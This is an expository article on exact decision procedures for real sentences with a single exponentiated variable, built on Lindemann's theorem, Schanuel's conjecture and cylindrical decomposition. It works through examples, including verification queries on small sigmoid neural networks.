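# Exact decision procedures for restricted exponential-polynomial formulas, and their reach on small sigmoid networks

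## What makes a formula with an exponential hard to decide?

A decision procedure is an algorithm that takes any statement of a given class, always stops, and correctly answers true or false. Such procedures exist for statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparison. Nobody knows whether one exists when statements can also use the exponential function e^x. The logician Alfred Tarski raised the question in the mid-twentieth century, and the only positive answer so far depends on an unproved conjecture in number theory. Logicians and computer scientists have, however, found exact procedures for narrower classes of exponential statements. These procedures are relevant to neural networks because some networks apply the sigmoid, a fraction with an exponential in its denominator, at every neuron. Answering a question such as "can this network ever output more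 than 3/4?" then means deciding whether an exponential statement about real numbers is true.

### Polynomial sentences

A first-order sentence over the reals combines equations and inequalities using "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", and every variable in it is governed by a quantifier. For example, "for every x there exists a y with y² = x" is a sentence, and it is false because −1 has no real square root. Without "for every x", it is only a formula, because x is free and "there exists a y with y² = x" is true for some values of x and false for others. The quantifiers range over all real numbers, and the polynomial case is tractable because the language has no way to say "for every whole number".

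Tarski proved in 1951 that an algorithm can decide every first-order sentence whose terms are polynomials with integer coefficients, as Berarducci and Gallinaro recount in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026). He used quantifier elimination, which rewrites a formula as an equivalent one without "for all" or "there exists". For example, "there exists an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0. The algorithm eliminates quantifiers from the innermost outwards. Because a sentence has no free variables, this leaves a combination of comparisons between integers, such as 3 < 5.

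Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which George Collins introduced in the 1970s, is the standard algorithm for quantifier elimination over the reals. It divides n-dimensional space into finitely many cells on which each of the given polynomials has a constant sign, so testing one point per cell is enough. The algorithm first eliminates one variable at a time. From the polynomials in n variables, it computes polynomials in n − 1 variables whose zeros mark where roots in the last variable appear, disappear or collide. It repeats this until one variable is left, finds the roots on that line, and then adds the variables back one by one, stacking new cells over each existing cell. The elimination phase makes the algorithm slow, because eliminating a variable from two polynomials of degree d can leave a polynomial of degree d². The degree can therefore square at every step and reach d^(2^(n−1))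 after n − 1 steps. Cubics in five variables can lead to degree 3^16, about 43 million. This growth is called doubly exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially with n. James Davenport and Joos Heintz showed in 1988 that every method of quantifier elimination over the reals has doubly exponential growth in the worst case.

However, the running time depends heavily on how the quantifiers alternate. In *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers*, Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti use an algorithm by Basu, Pollack and Roy whose running time has an exponent proportional to the product of the sizes of the quantifier blocks. A sentence with a single block of n "there exists" quantifiers therefore takes time singly exponential in n. The double exponential returns when "for all" and "there exists" keep alternating, because each new block multiplies the exponent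 by its size.

### Adding the exponential function

Tarski asked in the same work whether his result still holds when formulas can use e^x as well as addition and multiplication. This question is called Tarski's exponential problem. Such formulas can also express logarithms, since x = ln y means e^x = y, along with real powers of positive numbers, the hyperbolic functions and the sigmoid.

Tarski's method does not extend to formulas with e^x, because a counterexample due to Osgood rules out quantifier elimination for the enlarged language. But the sets these formulas define are still well behaved. Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every such formula is equivalent to one with only "there exists" in front. This means that every definable set is a projection of the zero set of an exponential polynomial, an expression p(x₁, …, xₙ, e^x₁, …, e^xₙ) where p is a polynomial. Askold Khovanskii had already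 shown that such a zero set has finitely many connected pieces, so any set of real numbers definable with e^x is a finite union of intervals and single points, just as in the polynomial case. The difficulty comes from the arithmetic of individual numbers rather than the geometry of the sets.

### The zero test

In the sentence "there exist x and y with e^x = 2, e^y = 3 and 2000xy = 1523", the first two equations force x = ln 2 and y = ln 3, so the sentence is true exactly when ln 2 · ln 3 = 0.7615. To seven decimals the product is 0.7615000, but more digits give 0.76150001042…, so the sentence is false.

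The computation could stop there only because the two sides differ. If they had been equal, the eighth decimal of their difference would have been zero, as would every later one, and no number of zeros would have justified the answer "true". Deciding whether an expression is exactly zero is called the zero test. Approximation with controlled error will eventually prove that a non-zero number is non-zero, but it can never prove that a number is zero.

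No algorithm can always decide whether a number is zero if the number is known only through a program that computes its digits. Any computer program defines a number r that is 2^(−k) if the program halts at step k and 0 if it never halts. Running the program for n steps gives r to within 2^(−n), but a method for telling whether r = 0 would solve the halting problem. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti remark that someone who has only a program for a number ξ cannot even check whether ξ = 2.

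Polynomial sentences avoid this difficulty because they lead only to algebraic numbers, the roots of non-zero polynomials with integer coefficients. If an algebraic number is not zero, its absolute value is above a positive bound that can be computed from the expression for the number. The simplest case is a + b√2 with integers a and b, not both zero. Multiplying it by a − b√2 gives a² − 2b², which is a non-zero integer and so at least 1 in absolute value. Hence |a + b√2| is at least 1/(|a| + 2|b|). If a and b have at most three digits, the number is either zero or larger than 1/3000 in absolute value, and an approximation with error below 1/6000 is enough to determine which.

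The same method would work for exponentials if someone could compute the gap. Khovanskii's theorem shows that n exponential polynomial equations in n unknowns have only finitely many non-singular solutions, which are those where the matrix of first derivatives is invertible. Any further exponential polynomial therefore takes finitely many values at these solutions, so there is a positive integer t such that each value is either zero or larger than 1/t in absolute value. Given t, an algorithm could find the sign of each value by approximating it to within 1/(2t). The theorem guarantees that t exists but doesn't provide a way to compute it from the equations, and this is the obstacle to solving Tarski's problem.

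### Lindemann's theorem and Schanuel's conjecture

Number theory can settle some zero tests without computing digits. A real or complex number that is not algebraic is called transcendental, and Lindemann's theorem states that e^a is transcendental whenever a is algebraic and not zero. If ln 2 were algebraic, then e^(ln 2) = 2 would be transcendental, but 2 is algebraic. So ln 2 is transcendental, and for every non-zero polynomial p with integer coefficients, the zero test p(ln 2) = 0 has the answer "no" without any computation. *Irrationality and differential equations* (Litt, 2026) gives an example in which a new method shows, with some labour, that (1/√5)·ln((3 + √5)/2) is irrational, while Weierstrass's generalisation of Lindemann's theorem gives the stronger result that it is transcendental, arguably more simply.

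The theorem also lets us decide whether p(a, e^a) is zero when a is a non-zero algebraic number. The expression is a polynomial in the transcendental number e^a with algebraic coefficients, so it is zero only if every coefficient is zero, which can be tested with the exact methods above. This is enough to decide sentences with a single exponentiated variable, as the next section explains.

It does not reach ln 2 and ln 3 together. For that one wants Schanuel's conjecture, which D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, state for complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients, not all zero, equals zero. The conjecture is that among the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ there are always at least n between which no polynomial relation with integer coefficients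 holds. (For n = 1 and algebraic z₁ this is Lindemann's theorem again: one of z₁ and e^z₁ must be transcendental, and it cannot be z₁.)

*Joint distribution of leftmost digits in positional notation and Schanuels's conjecture* (2026) works out an example with logarithms of distinct primes. Because whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, ln 2 and ln 3 are linearly independent over the rationals. The conjecture then implies that two of the four numbers ln 2, ln 3, 2 and 3 satisfy no polynomial relation. Since 2 and 3 are integers, neither can belong to such a pair, so the pair must be ln 2 and ln 3. Their product therefore differs from 0.7615 and from every other rational number. Numerical work can refute each false equation individually, but it cannot prove the general claim.

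*Raising to powers on the unit circle* (2026) presents Schanuel's conjecture for numbers alongside the version for functions, which James Ax proved. Mathematicians understand well when exponential functions satisfy an identity everywhere, but they cannot rule out an accidental coincidence at a single point.

Angus Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the full theory of the reals with exponentiation is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers. Berarducci and Gallinaro gave a second proof by showing that, under the same assumption, an explicit list of axioms proves or refutes every sentence, so a systematic search through all proofs must end. Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture, so a positive answer to Tarski's problem, which asks whether the theory is decidable, would also establish a new result in number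 theory.

### Status in December 2026

Neither Schanuel's conjecture nor Tarski's exponential problem had a reported solution by 6 December 2026. This could no longer be assumed after 6 October, when OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and released a large number of results by an unreleased model, many with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 the model attempted. Some of the results are on related problems. The logic titles in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection dated 7 October, include one on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, and a paper listed under theoretical computer science concerns the complexity of real sentences with one change of quantifier. None of the logic titles concerns the real exponential field.

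Mathematicians who wrote after the release treated Schanuel's conjecture as open. In November, D'Aquino and Eterović posted a theorem about common zeros of exponential polynomials that assumes the conjecture, and they would have had every reason to drop that assumption if it had been proved. Litt, in a survey dated 25 November, described transcendental number theory as a field where even questions "very close to the ground" seem far from an answer.

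### Why sine is worse

With an unrestricted sine function, the corresponding problem is known to be undecidable, so no conjecture could make it decidable. The zeros of sin x are the whole multiples of π, and π is the smallest positive one, so a first-order formula can define the integers as the numbers n with sin(πn) = 0. Formulas can then express the missing phrase "every whole number" and therefore the arithmetic of the integers, for which no decision procedure exists. The problem is also undecidable with the exponential of a complex variable, which *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) distinguishes from the real exponential because it oscillates infinitely often.

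D. Richardson proved that, even with only one real variable, no algorithm can tell whether a function has a real root when the function may combine 1, ln 2, π, x, sin x and e^x by addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition. P. S. Wang later showed that this result holds without ln 2 and e^x. Laczkovich (2025) traces this history in *Schanuel's conjecture and the roots of elementary functions*.

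An example from Laczkovich shows how number theory enters the problem. The function 2 + cos x + cos x² has a real root only if both cosines can equal −1 at once. Then x and x² would both be odd multiples of π, which would make π a ratio of two odd integers. Since π is irrational, there is no root. Yet the function comes arbitrarily close to zero as x grows, so a numerical search would keep finding better candidates without ever finding a solution. Deciding whether the related function (x² + 1)(2 + cos x + cos x²) − 1 is ever negative is harder, and even Schanuel's conjecture seems to Laczkovich too weak to settle it.

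### Sigmoid networks as exponential sentences

The sigmoid is the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It rises from 0 to 1, passes through 1/2 at x = 0, and contains no oscillation, so it stays on the safe side of the line that sine crosses. A network with one hidden layer of h sigmoid neurons computes

N(x) = c₀ + c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_hσ(w_h·x + b_h),

where x is the list of inputs, each w_j is a list of weights, and the b_j and c_j are further numbers fixed by training. The weighted sum w_j·x + b_j is the pre-activation of neuron j. A verification query is a question of the form "is there an input in this region whose output breaks this property?", where the region might be a box of allowed inputs and the property an upper limit on N(x).

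A query is easy to translate into a first-order sentence. Each neuron gets a variable z for its pre-activation and a variable y for its output, with the constraint y·(1 + e^(−z)) = 1. If the weights are rational, everything else is a polynomial equation or inequality, so the query becomes a sentence with only "there exists" quantifiers in front and one exponentiated variable per hidden neuron. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti list network verification among the areas where researchers have used Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem to obtain decidability, assuming Schanuel's conjecture. A later section shows that the general problem is equivalent to Tarski's problem.

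A two-neuron network shows where the zero test arises. Let N(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(2x − 1) for a single input x between 0 and 1, and let the query be whether N(x) ≥ 3/4 for some such x. The answer is no, because the maximum of N is 3σ(1/3) − 1, about 0.7477, at x = 1/3. Computing enough digits would also settle the query for any rational limit closer to the maximum. By Lindemann's theorem e^(−1/3) is transcendental, and so is 3σ(1/3) − 1, so the maximum can never equal a rational limit. This argument works because the network was chosen to have its maximum at a rational x. For most weights the maximum is not at a rational x, and no argument this simple rules out a tie between the maximum and the limit.

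Ties do occur, and in quite ordinary statements. One that recurs in the following sections is the inequality

σ(x) ≤ 1/2 + x/4 for all x ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is the tangent to the sigmoid at 0, so the two sides are equal there and separate very slowly. At x = 0.01 they differ by only about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Evaluating both sides with a small error can confirm the inequality for every x above some positive bound, but on any interval that begins at 0, the error exceeds the difference when x is close enough to 0. An exact procedure has to establish that the two sides are equal at 0.

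### Ways to restrict the problem

An unconditional procedure, one that relies on no unproved conjecture, has to avoid the zero tests that nobody can perform. The most direct way is to limit which variables appear in an exponent. With only one exponentiated variable, Lindemann's theorem covers the cases that matter. That is enough to decide the tangent inequality above, but not the sentence about ln 2 · ln 3, which needs two exponentiated variables.

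Another option is to limit the functions or the base. Instead of e^x for every real x, one can allow only the integer powers of a fixed number such as 2, e or π. Number theorists have proved explicit lower bounds, of the kind missing in general, for these numbers, and Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti turn such bounds into limits on running time. One can also allow a larger family of functions, the Pfaffian functions, whose equations have finitely many isolated solutions. Algorithms for Pfaffian functions describe the solution sets in detail, but they assume an oracle, a subroutine that performs the zero test, and no general algorithm for that test is available.

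The remaining option is to give up completeness, so the program sometimes returns no answer. MetiTarski, an automatic theorem prover, replaces e^x with polynomials or ratios of polynomials that bound it from above or below, then passes the resulting polynomial problem to a procedure descended from Tarski's. Any inequality it proves is true. If it fails, the inequality may be false or the bounds may be too loose.

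## How can a sentence be decided when only one variable is exponentiated?

Lindemann's theorem concerns one number and its exponential, so it is natural to ask how much it can decide when only one variable appears in an exponent. Achatz, McCallum and Weispfenning (2008), in *Deciding polynomial-exponential problems*, answered with a decision procedure that needs no unproved conjecture. It accepts prenex sentences, which have all their quantifiers at the front, over polynomials with integer coefficients. Only the outermost quantified variable may occur in the exponential function. Such a sentence has the form

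Qx Q₂x₂ … Q_nx_n φ(x, e^x, x₂, …, x_n),

where each Q is "for all" or "there exists" and φ combines polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not".

### What fits into the class

The inner variables x₂, …, x_n can multiply each other and e^x freely. Powers such as e^(3x) are allowed because e^(3x) = (e^x)³. Terms in e^(−x) are also allowed, because multiplying an inequality by a power of e^x removes them and, since e^x is always positive, preserves its direction. An algebraic constant such as √2 can be represented by an inner variable w with w² = 2 and w > 0.

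The position of x among the quantifiers matters. In the sentence "there exists a z such that e^x ≥ zx for all x", the exponentiated variable is the inner one. The condition on z holds exactly when 0 ≤ z ≤ e, because the smallest value of e^x/x for positive x is e, and a negative z fails when x is a large negative number. No combination of polynomial inequalities in z with integer coefficients describes this interval, since any set described that way has algebraic endpoints and e is not algebraic. Eliminating x would therefore lead outside the polynomial language. When x is outermost, the procedure never has to eliminate it in this sense and only has to determine what happens along one line.

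When all the quantifiers are "there exists", their order doesn't matter, so any variable can go first. The exponent can also be an expression rather than a single variable. Anai and Weispfenning (2001), in *Deciding Linear-Trigonometric Problems*, handle the sine or cosine of a weighted sum of several variables by introducing a new outermost variable equal to the sum. The same method works for exponentials, so e^(−x²) becomes e^u with u = −x², and a sigmoid applied to a weighted sum of many inputs needs only one exponentiated variable.

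Such sentences arise in differential privacy. A randomised program is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. A claim that a program is private for every ε > 0 starts with "for all ε", and ε is the only variable in an exponent. *Deciding Differential Privacy for Programs with Finite Inputs and Outputs* (2019) uses this fragment for its decidability results and credits McCallum and Weispfenning with proving the fragment decidable.

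### Removing the inner variables

The procedure first replaces e^x with a new variable y that is independent of x. The formula inside the outermost quantifier then contains only polynomials, so ordinary quantifier elimination can remove x₂, …, x_n. This produces a quantifier-free formula ψ(x, y) that is equivalent to the polynomial formula for all real x and y. The equivalence therefore holds when y = e^x, so e^x can be substituted back for y.

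One example is the sentence "there exist an x > 0 and a z with z² + 2xz + e^x = 0". Replacing e^x with y gives z² + 2xz + y = 0, which has a real solution z exactly when x² − y ≥ 0. The sentence is therefore true exactly when some x > 0 satisfies x² − e^x ≥ 0.

Geometrically, the formula ψ describes a region of the (x, y)-plane whose boundary lies on finitely many polynomial curves. A sentence that begins with "there exists" is true if the graph of e^x enters this region, and one that begins with "for all" is true if the graph stays inside it. So the algorithm has to find where the graph crosses each boundary curve and put the crossings in order. The crossings are easy to approximate, but two of them might coincide, and then no amount of approximation would separate them.

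### The only algebraic point on the graph

Lindemann's theorem removes this danger almost entirely, because it implies that (0, 1) is the only point on the graph of e^x whose coordinates are both algebraic. Polynomial curves can meet each other only at algebraic points, unless they share a component.

The tool for proving this is the resultant. Let p(x, y) and q(x, y) be polynomials with integer coefficients that are coprime, meaning that they have no common factor except constants. Their resultant with respect to y is a polynomial R(x), computed from the coefficients of p and q, that satisfies

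R(x) = A(x, y)·p(x, y) + B(x, y)·q(x, y)

for some polynomials A and B. Because p and q are coprime, R is not the zero polynomial. (If one of them does not contain y at all, that polynomial can itself serve as R.)

Suppose p(x, e^x) and q(x, e^x) are both zero at some number r. Substituting x = r and y = e^r into the identity makes the right-hand side zero, so R(r) = 0 and r is algebraic. Eliminating x instead of y gives a non-zero polynomial S(y) with S(e^r) = 0, so e^r is algebraic too. By Lindemann's theorem, r must be 0.

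For x² − y and 2x − y, the resultants are x² − 2x and y² − 4y up to sign and constant factors. The curves y = x² and y = 2x meet at (0, 0) and (2, 4), and the graph of e^x goes through neither point.

This gives the procedure a complete zero test. It factors every polynomial in ψ into irreducible factors, which cannot be split further over the rational numbers. At x = 0, it substitutes 0 for x and 1 for e^x and does integer arithmetic. At any other number, two different irreducible factors cannot both be zero, so if they have roots in overlapping intervals, the roots are different and computing more digits eventually separates the intervals.

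### Finding the roots of p(x, e^x)

It remains to find the roots of a single function f(x) = p(x, e^x), which may have several. Grouping the terms by powers of the exponential gives

f(x) = a₀(x) + a₁(x)e^x + … + a_m(x)e^(mx),

where the a_k are ordinary polynomials with integer coefficients. Dividing by a power of e^x if necessary, one can assume that a₀ is not zero. The coefficient of e^(kx) in the derivative f′ is a_k′ + k·a_k. For k ≥ 1 this has the same degree as a_k, but for k = 0 it is just a₀′, whose degree is one lower. After deg a₀ + 1 differentiations, the term without an exponential has disappeared. Every remaining term contains e^x, and dividing by e^x leaves the roots unchanged because e^x is never zero. The highest power of e^x has now fallen by one. Repeating the process removes the exponentials one power at a time until only an ordinary polynomial of the same degree as a_m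 is left.

*Reachability Analysis of Linear System* (2022) describes the root isolation in McCallum and Weispfenning's method as a combination of this modified differentiation, called pseudo-differentiation, with Rolle's theorem and Lindemann's theorem. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative of a differentiable function has a root between any two roots of the function, so f has at most one root between two neighbouring roots of f′. The algorithm therefore works backwards through the sequence, starting with the final polynomial, whose roots it isolates by standard methods. It uses those roots to find the roots of the function before it, and continues until it reaches f.

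Once the algorithm has isolated the roots r₁ < … < r_k of f′, it can use them to find the roots of f. Between neighbouring roots of f′, and on the two unbounded intervals at the ends, f is strictly monotonic. If f has opposite signs at the two ends of an interval, it has exactly one root inside, which repeated halving locates to any desired precision. If the signs are equal, there is no root inside. If f(r_i) = 0, then r_i is a root of f, and the intervals on either side of it contain no others.

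So the algorithm must determine whether f is positive, negative or zero at each r_i. If r_i = 0, it substitutes directly. Otherwise, it splits the polynomial that belongs to f′ into irreducible factors and evaluates them at r_i with increasing precision. Their product is zero at r_i, and at most one of them can be zero there, so some finite precision is enough to show that all but one are non-zero. The remaining factor must then be zero, which computing its digits could not have shown directly. Then f(r_i) = 0 exactly when this factor also divides p. If it does not, f(r_i) is non-zero, and computing more digits reveals its sign.

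If p is irreducible, f can have a multiple root only at x = 0. A multiple root is a common root of f and f′, and their corresponding polynomials are coprime. This is because differentiation does not raise the degree in x or y, so p could divide the polynomial for f′ only if f′ were a constant multiple of f. That happens only when f is a multiple of e^(cx), which has no roots.

The sequence also limits how many roots there can be. Each differentiation loses at most one root, so f has at most

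(deg a₀ + 1) + (deg a₁ + 1) + … + (deg a_m + 1) − 1

real roots, counted with multiplicity. (Any a_k that is zero contributes nothing.) A polynomial of degree 10 in x and 3 in e^x thus has at most 43 roots, which take up to 33 differentiations to find.

### How far out roots can lie

To decide the signs on the unbounded intervals, the algorithm needs a point beyond which f has no roots. Let d be the highest power of x in p and H the largest absolute value of its coefficients. If p is not divisible by y, every real root of p(x, e^x) satisfies

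|x| < max(H + 1, (d + 1)²).

For large positive x, the term with the highest power of e^x outweighs all the others combined. When x ≥ H + 1, Cauchy's estimate for polynomials shows that |a_m(x)| ≥ 1 and that every other |a_k(x)| is below x^(d+1). The top term is therefore at least e^(mx) in absolute value, and the lower terms together stay below x^(d+1)·e^(mx)/(e^x − 1). The top term is larger once e^x ≥ x^(d+1) + 1, which holds for every x ≥ max(2, (d + 1)²). For large negative x, the term a₀(x) dominates, by the same estimates with the powers of e^x in reverse order.

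This bound is loose, and sharper ones exist for special forms. *Exponential Polynomials and Generalized Lambert W Function* combines Cauchy's bound with Sturm sequences, which count the real roots of a polynomial in an interval. It also gives more specific results for equations in which e^(−cx) equals a polynomial or a ratio of two polynomials.

### Testing sample points

Once the algorithm has isolated and ordered the roots of all the irreducible factors in ψ, it evaluates ψ at every root and at one rational point in each of the intervals the roots define. One point per interval is enough because no factor changes sign within an interval, so ψ keeps the same truth value throughout it. A sentence that begins with "there exists" is true if at least one of these sample points satisfies ψ, and a sentence that begins with "for all" is true if they all do.

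The sentence about z² + 2xz + e^x = 0 leads to f = x² − e^x. Its derivatives are f′ = 2x − e^x, f″ = 2 − e^x and f‴ = −e^x, and dividing f‴ by e^x leaves the constant −1. Since f‴ has no roots, f″ is strictly decreasing, with a single root at ln 2. f′ reaches its maximum there, 2 ln 2 − 2, which is about −0.61. We can tell that this maximum is not zero without computing any digits, because 2x − y and 2 − y, where y stands for e^x, are different irreducible polynomials and ln 2 is not 0. So f′ is negative everywhere and f has exactly one root, which lies between −1 and 0 because f(−1) is positive and f(0) = −1. The root is about −0.7035.

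The condition x > 0 adds another root at 0. Suitable sample points are −1, the root near −0.7035, −0.5, 0 and 1. None of them satisfies both x > 0 and x² − e^x ≥ 0, so the sentence is false. Without the condition x > 0, the sentence would be true, since x = −1 gives a solution with z about 1.795.

### The tangent inequality for the sigmoid

The inequality σ(x) ≤ 1/2 + x/4 for x ≥ 0 defeats plain numerical evaluation because the two sides touch at 0. For the procedure, it is a short calculation. Writing σ(x) as e^x/(1 + e^x) and multiplying both sides by the positive number 4(1 + e^x) turns the inequality into

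g(x) = 2 + x + (x − 2)e^x ≥ 0.

The sentence to decide is "for all x, x < 0 or g(x) ≥ 0". There are no inner variables to eliminate. The part of g without an exponential, 2 + x, has degree 1, so two differentiations remove it:

g′(x) = 1 + (x − 1)e^x and g″(x) = xe^x.

Dividing g″ by e^x leaves the polynomial x, whose only root is 0, so g′ decreases until x = 0 and increases afterwards. By integer arithmetic, g′(0) = 1 + (0 − 1)·1 = 0, so g′ is positive everywhere else and g is strictly increasing. Since g(0) = 2 + 0 + (0 − 2)·1 = 0, the only root of g is 0. At the sample point 1, g(1) = 3 − e, about 0.28, which is positive. At the sample point 0, the inequality holds with equality, and at −1 the formula is true because x < 0. This calculation proves that the sentence is true.

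For the slightly flatter line in σ(x) ≤ 1/2 + x/5, the corresponding function is 5 + 2x + (2x − 5)e^x. Analyzing its derivatives gives three separate roots, at 0 and at about ±1.776. The function is negative between 0 and 1.776, so the inequality fails there. As the slope of the line grows from 1/5 to 1/4, the three roots move together, and at 1/4 they merge into a triple root at 0. The root count allows at most three roots for functions of this form.

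When the line has algebraic coefficients, the merger can happen only at 0. Suppose a line a + bx with algebraic coefficients is tangent to the sigmoid at r. Its slope b equals the sigmoid's slope there, σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), so σ(r) is algebraic, and so is e^r. The line meets the sigmoid at r, so a + br = σ(r), and since b is not zero, r is algebraic too. By Lindemann's theorem, r = 0. The tangent at 0 is therefore the only tangent to the sigmoid with algebraic coefficients, and the only one that can occur in a sentence in the class.

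### Logarithms, arctangents and bounded sines

The resultant argument uses only the fact that x and e^x are never both algebraic except at x = 0. Anai and Weispfenning call a function f strongly transcendental with exceptional point c if z and f(z) are never both algebraic for z ≠ c. The exponential and the arctangent have this property with exceptional point 0, and the natural logarithm has it with exceptional point 1, because ln 1 = 0. For any such function, two coprime polynomials p(x, f(x)) and q(x, f(x)) can share a root only at the exceptional point, where a direct calculation shows whether they do.

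In *Deciding polynomial-transcendental problems*, McCallum and Weispfenning (2006) presented a procedure for sentences of this wider kind and called the approach "cylindrical analytic decomposition", after Collins's cylindrical algebraic decomposition. Their journal article of the same title (McCallum and Weispfenning, 2012) applies it directly to the exponential, the natural logarithm and the arctangent. As before, only the outermost variable may occur in the function.

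For a polynomial in x and ln x, differentiation instead lowers the degree of the coefficient of the highest power of ln x. The derivative of a(x)(ln x)^m is a′(x)(ln x)^m plus a term with (ln x)^(m−1) and a factor 1/x. Repeated differentiation therefore removes the highest power of ln x and leaves powers of x in the denominators. Multiplying by a power of x clears these without changing the sign, because x is positive wherever ln x is defined. For the arctangent, the denominators are powers of 1 + x², which is also always positive.

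McCallum and Weispfenning (2012) reduce sentences with other functions to these cases. They treat hyperbolic functions, Gaussian functions such as e^(−x²), and trigonometric functions on a bounded interval. The hyperbolic tangent, for example, equals (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1). For x between −π and π, setting x = 2·arctan t gives sin x = 2t/(1 + t²) and cos x = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²), and t then becomes the outermost variable.

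When there is only one variable, checking a bounded interval can be enough to decide a formula over all the reals. Chen and Xia (2024), in *Reduction of Transcendental Decision Problems over the Reals*, consider polynomials in sin x and cos x whose coefficients come from a class of analytic functions. The class must be closed under differentiation, each non-zero function in it must have finitely many real roots, and an algorithm must be able to locate them. Chen and Xia prove that there are computable bounds N and M such that a quantifier-free formula in these functions holds for every real x if and only if it holds for every x between N and M. In one of their examples, the problem is to decide whether a weight bobbing on a spring under water will meet an object thrown from below. The positions involve e^(−t)·sin 3t, e^(−t)·cos 3t and e^(−2t). They meet after about 0.43 seconds, and a change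 of sign is enough to prove that they meet.

### Linear problems

Versions before the polynomial procedure allowed the other variables to occur only linearly. Weispfenning (2000), in *Deciding Linear-Transcendental Problems*, describes one that allows both real and integer variables, and a block of quantified variables that may occur in the transcendental function. Weispfenning characterises the admissible functions by axioms. These functions include the exponential of a polynomial, the hyperbolic functions and their inverses, and the arctangent. The method also yields sample solutions for existential sentences.

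Anai and Weispfenning's trigonometric version allows sine and cosine on the entire real line. In general this makes the theory undecidable, but here the formulas can only compare a trigonometric term with linear expressions. The algorithm replaces the term with a new variable z, eliminates the inner variables by methods for linear formulas, and puts the term back. For cosine, this leaves a set of comparisons between cos x and straight lines cx + d.

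A sloping line can meet the cosine only where its height is between −1 and 1, so its crossings lie in a bounded region. A horizontal line may cross the cosine infinitely often, but the crossings repeat every 2π. Anai and Weispfenning therefore use the lines and their intersections, plus an allowance of 2π, to choose a number s such that any satisfiable formula has a solution between −s and s. The endpoints of the solution intervals are crossings such as the solution of cos x = x/2, which has no standard notation. The algorithm determines which of two lines meets the cosine first by checking whether the lines' intersection (α, β) is above or below the cosine curve. Both coordinates are algebraic, so the intersection can lie on the curve, with cos α = β, only if α = 0.

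A sentence's truth can also depend on which numbers the quantifiers range over. "There exists an x with cos x = x" is true over the real numbers, with a solution near 0.739, but false over the real algebraic numbers, because that solution is transcendental. Anai and Weispfenning's procedure decides both versions.

### Free variables, software and running time

Deciding a sentence yields only "true" or "false", so a formula with free variables calls for quantifier elimination. *Quantifier elimination for a class of exponential polynomial formulas* (Xu, Li and Yang, 2015) gives a method for formulas in which the exponential may appear in the first variable. The method follows the phases of cylindrical decomposition: projection, root isolation, lifting and construction of a solution formula. Sample points are hard to represent because, above a root r of p(x, e^x), the next coordinate is a root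 of a polynomial whose coefficients contain r and e^r. That coordinate is usually not an algebraic number, so no integer polynomial can identify it. Xu, Li and Yang describe such points by triangular systems, which are lists of equations in which each equation determines one more coordinate from those before it. Their projection involves only the input variables, which is a practical advantage over adding y as a further variable because the computation required for cylindrical decomposition grows quickly with the number of variables.

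Achatz and colleagues implemented their procedure in Redlog, a package for working with first-order formulas in the open-source computer algebra system REDUCE. Redlog's *Computing with Logic* dates the package's public release to 1995 and lists more than 100 functions for manipulating formulas. McCallum and Weispfenning (2012) report an implementation of the extended procedure for the exponential case only.

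Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti state that no complexity bound is known for this line of procedures. Eliminating the inner variables has a known doubly exponential bound, and the number of roots also has a known bound. The correctness argument does not bound the precision needed to separate two roots, because Lindemann's theorem guarantees that they differ but gives no lower limit on the difference. The argument therefore proves that the refinement stops, but not how soon. For example, the polynomials y − 2 and 1000000x − 693147 lead to the roots ln 2 and 0.693147, which differ by less than 2 × 10⁻⁷. For larger polynomials the gap could be far smaller, and a bound on the running time would need an explicit lower limit on it. *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* (2019) obtains complexity bounds for polynomials in several variables and one exponential e^h, where h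 is a polynomial, but only for formulas with a single block of quantifiers.

### A second exponent, or a constant such as e

The one-variable argument does not extend to two exponentiated variables x and z. With one variable, an isolated root r satisfies one polynomial relation between r and e^r, and a tie with another root would add a second independent relation. Both numbers would then be algebraic, which contradicts Lindemann's theorem for r ≠ 0. With two variables, there are four numbers, x, z, e^x and e^z. Isolating a point normally takes two equations, and a tie adds a third. Four numbers that satisfy three relations can still all be transcendental, so Lindemann's theorem gives no contradiction. Schanuel's conjecture would give one, because it allows at most two independent relations when x and z are linearly independent over the rationals. The sentence with e^x = 2, e^y = 3 and 2000xy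 = 1523 is an example with three equations.

Macintyre and Wilkie's test for whether an exponential polynomial in several variables has a real zero assumes Schanuel's conjecture for this reason. Berarducci and Gallinaro explain that an unconditional test would make the full theory decidable.

Even a single variable can cause the same problem if its exponents have an irrational ratio, as in e^x and e^(√2·x). Neither is a rational power of the other, so the formula needs two new variables instead of one. Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell, in *On the Zeros of Exponential Polynomials*, study a wider family, the real-valued solutions of linear differential equations with algebraic coefficients. They prove that an algorithm can decide whether such a function has a real root when the equation has order at most 8. Their proof also assumes Schanuel's conjecture.

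Allowing a constant such as e in the coefficients amounts to exponentiating a second variable, since e = e^u with u = 1. For example, to decide e^x ≥ e·x, we have to handle the function e^x − e·x and its derivative e^x − e, which share a root at x = 1 rather than at 0. The resultants of two polynomials with e among their coefficients show only that a common root r and its exponential e^r are roots of polynomials whose coefficients may also contain e. Both r = 0 and r = 1 meet this condition. Schanuel's conjecture implies that r = e does not, but Lindemann's theorem is not enough to settle that case.

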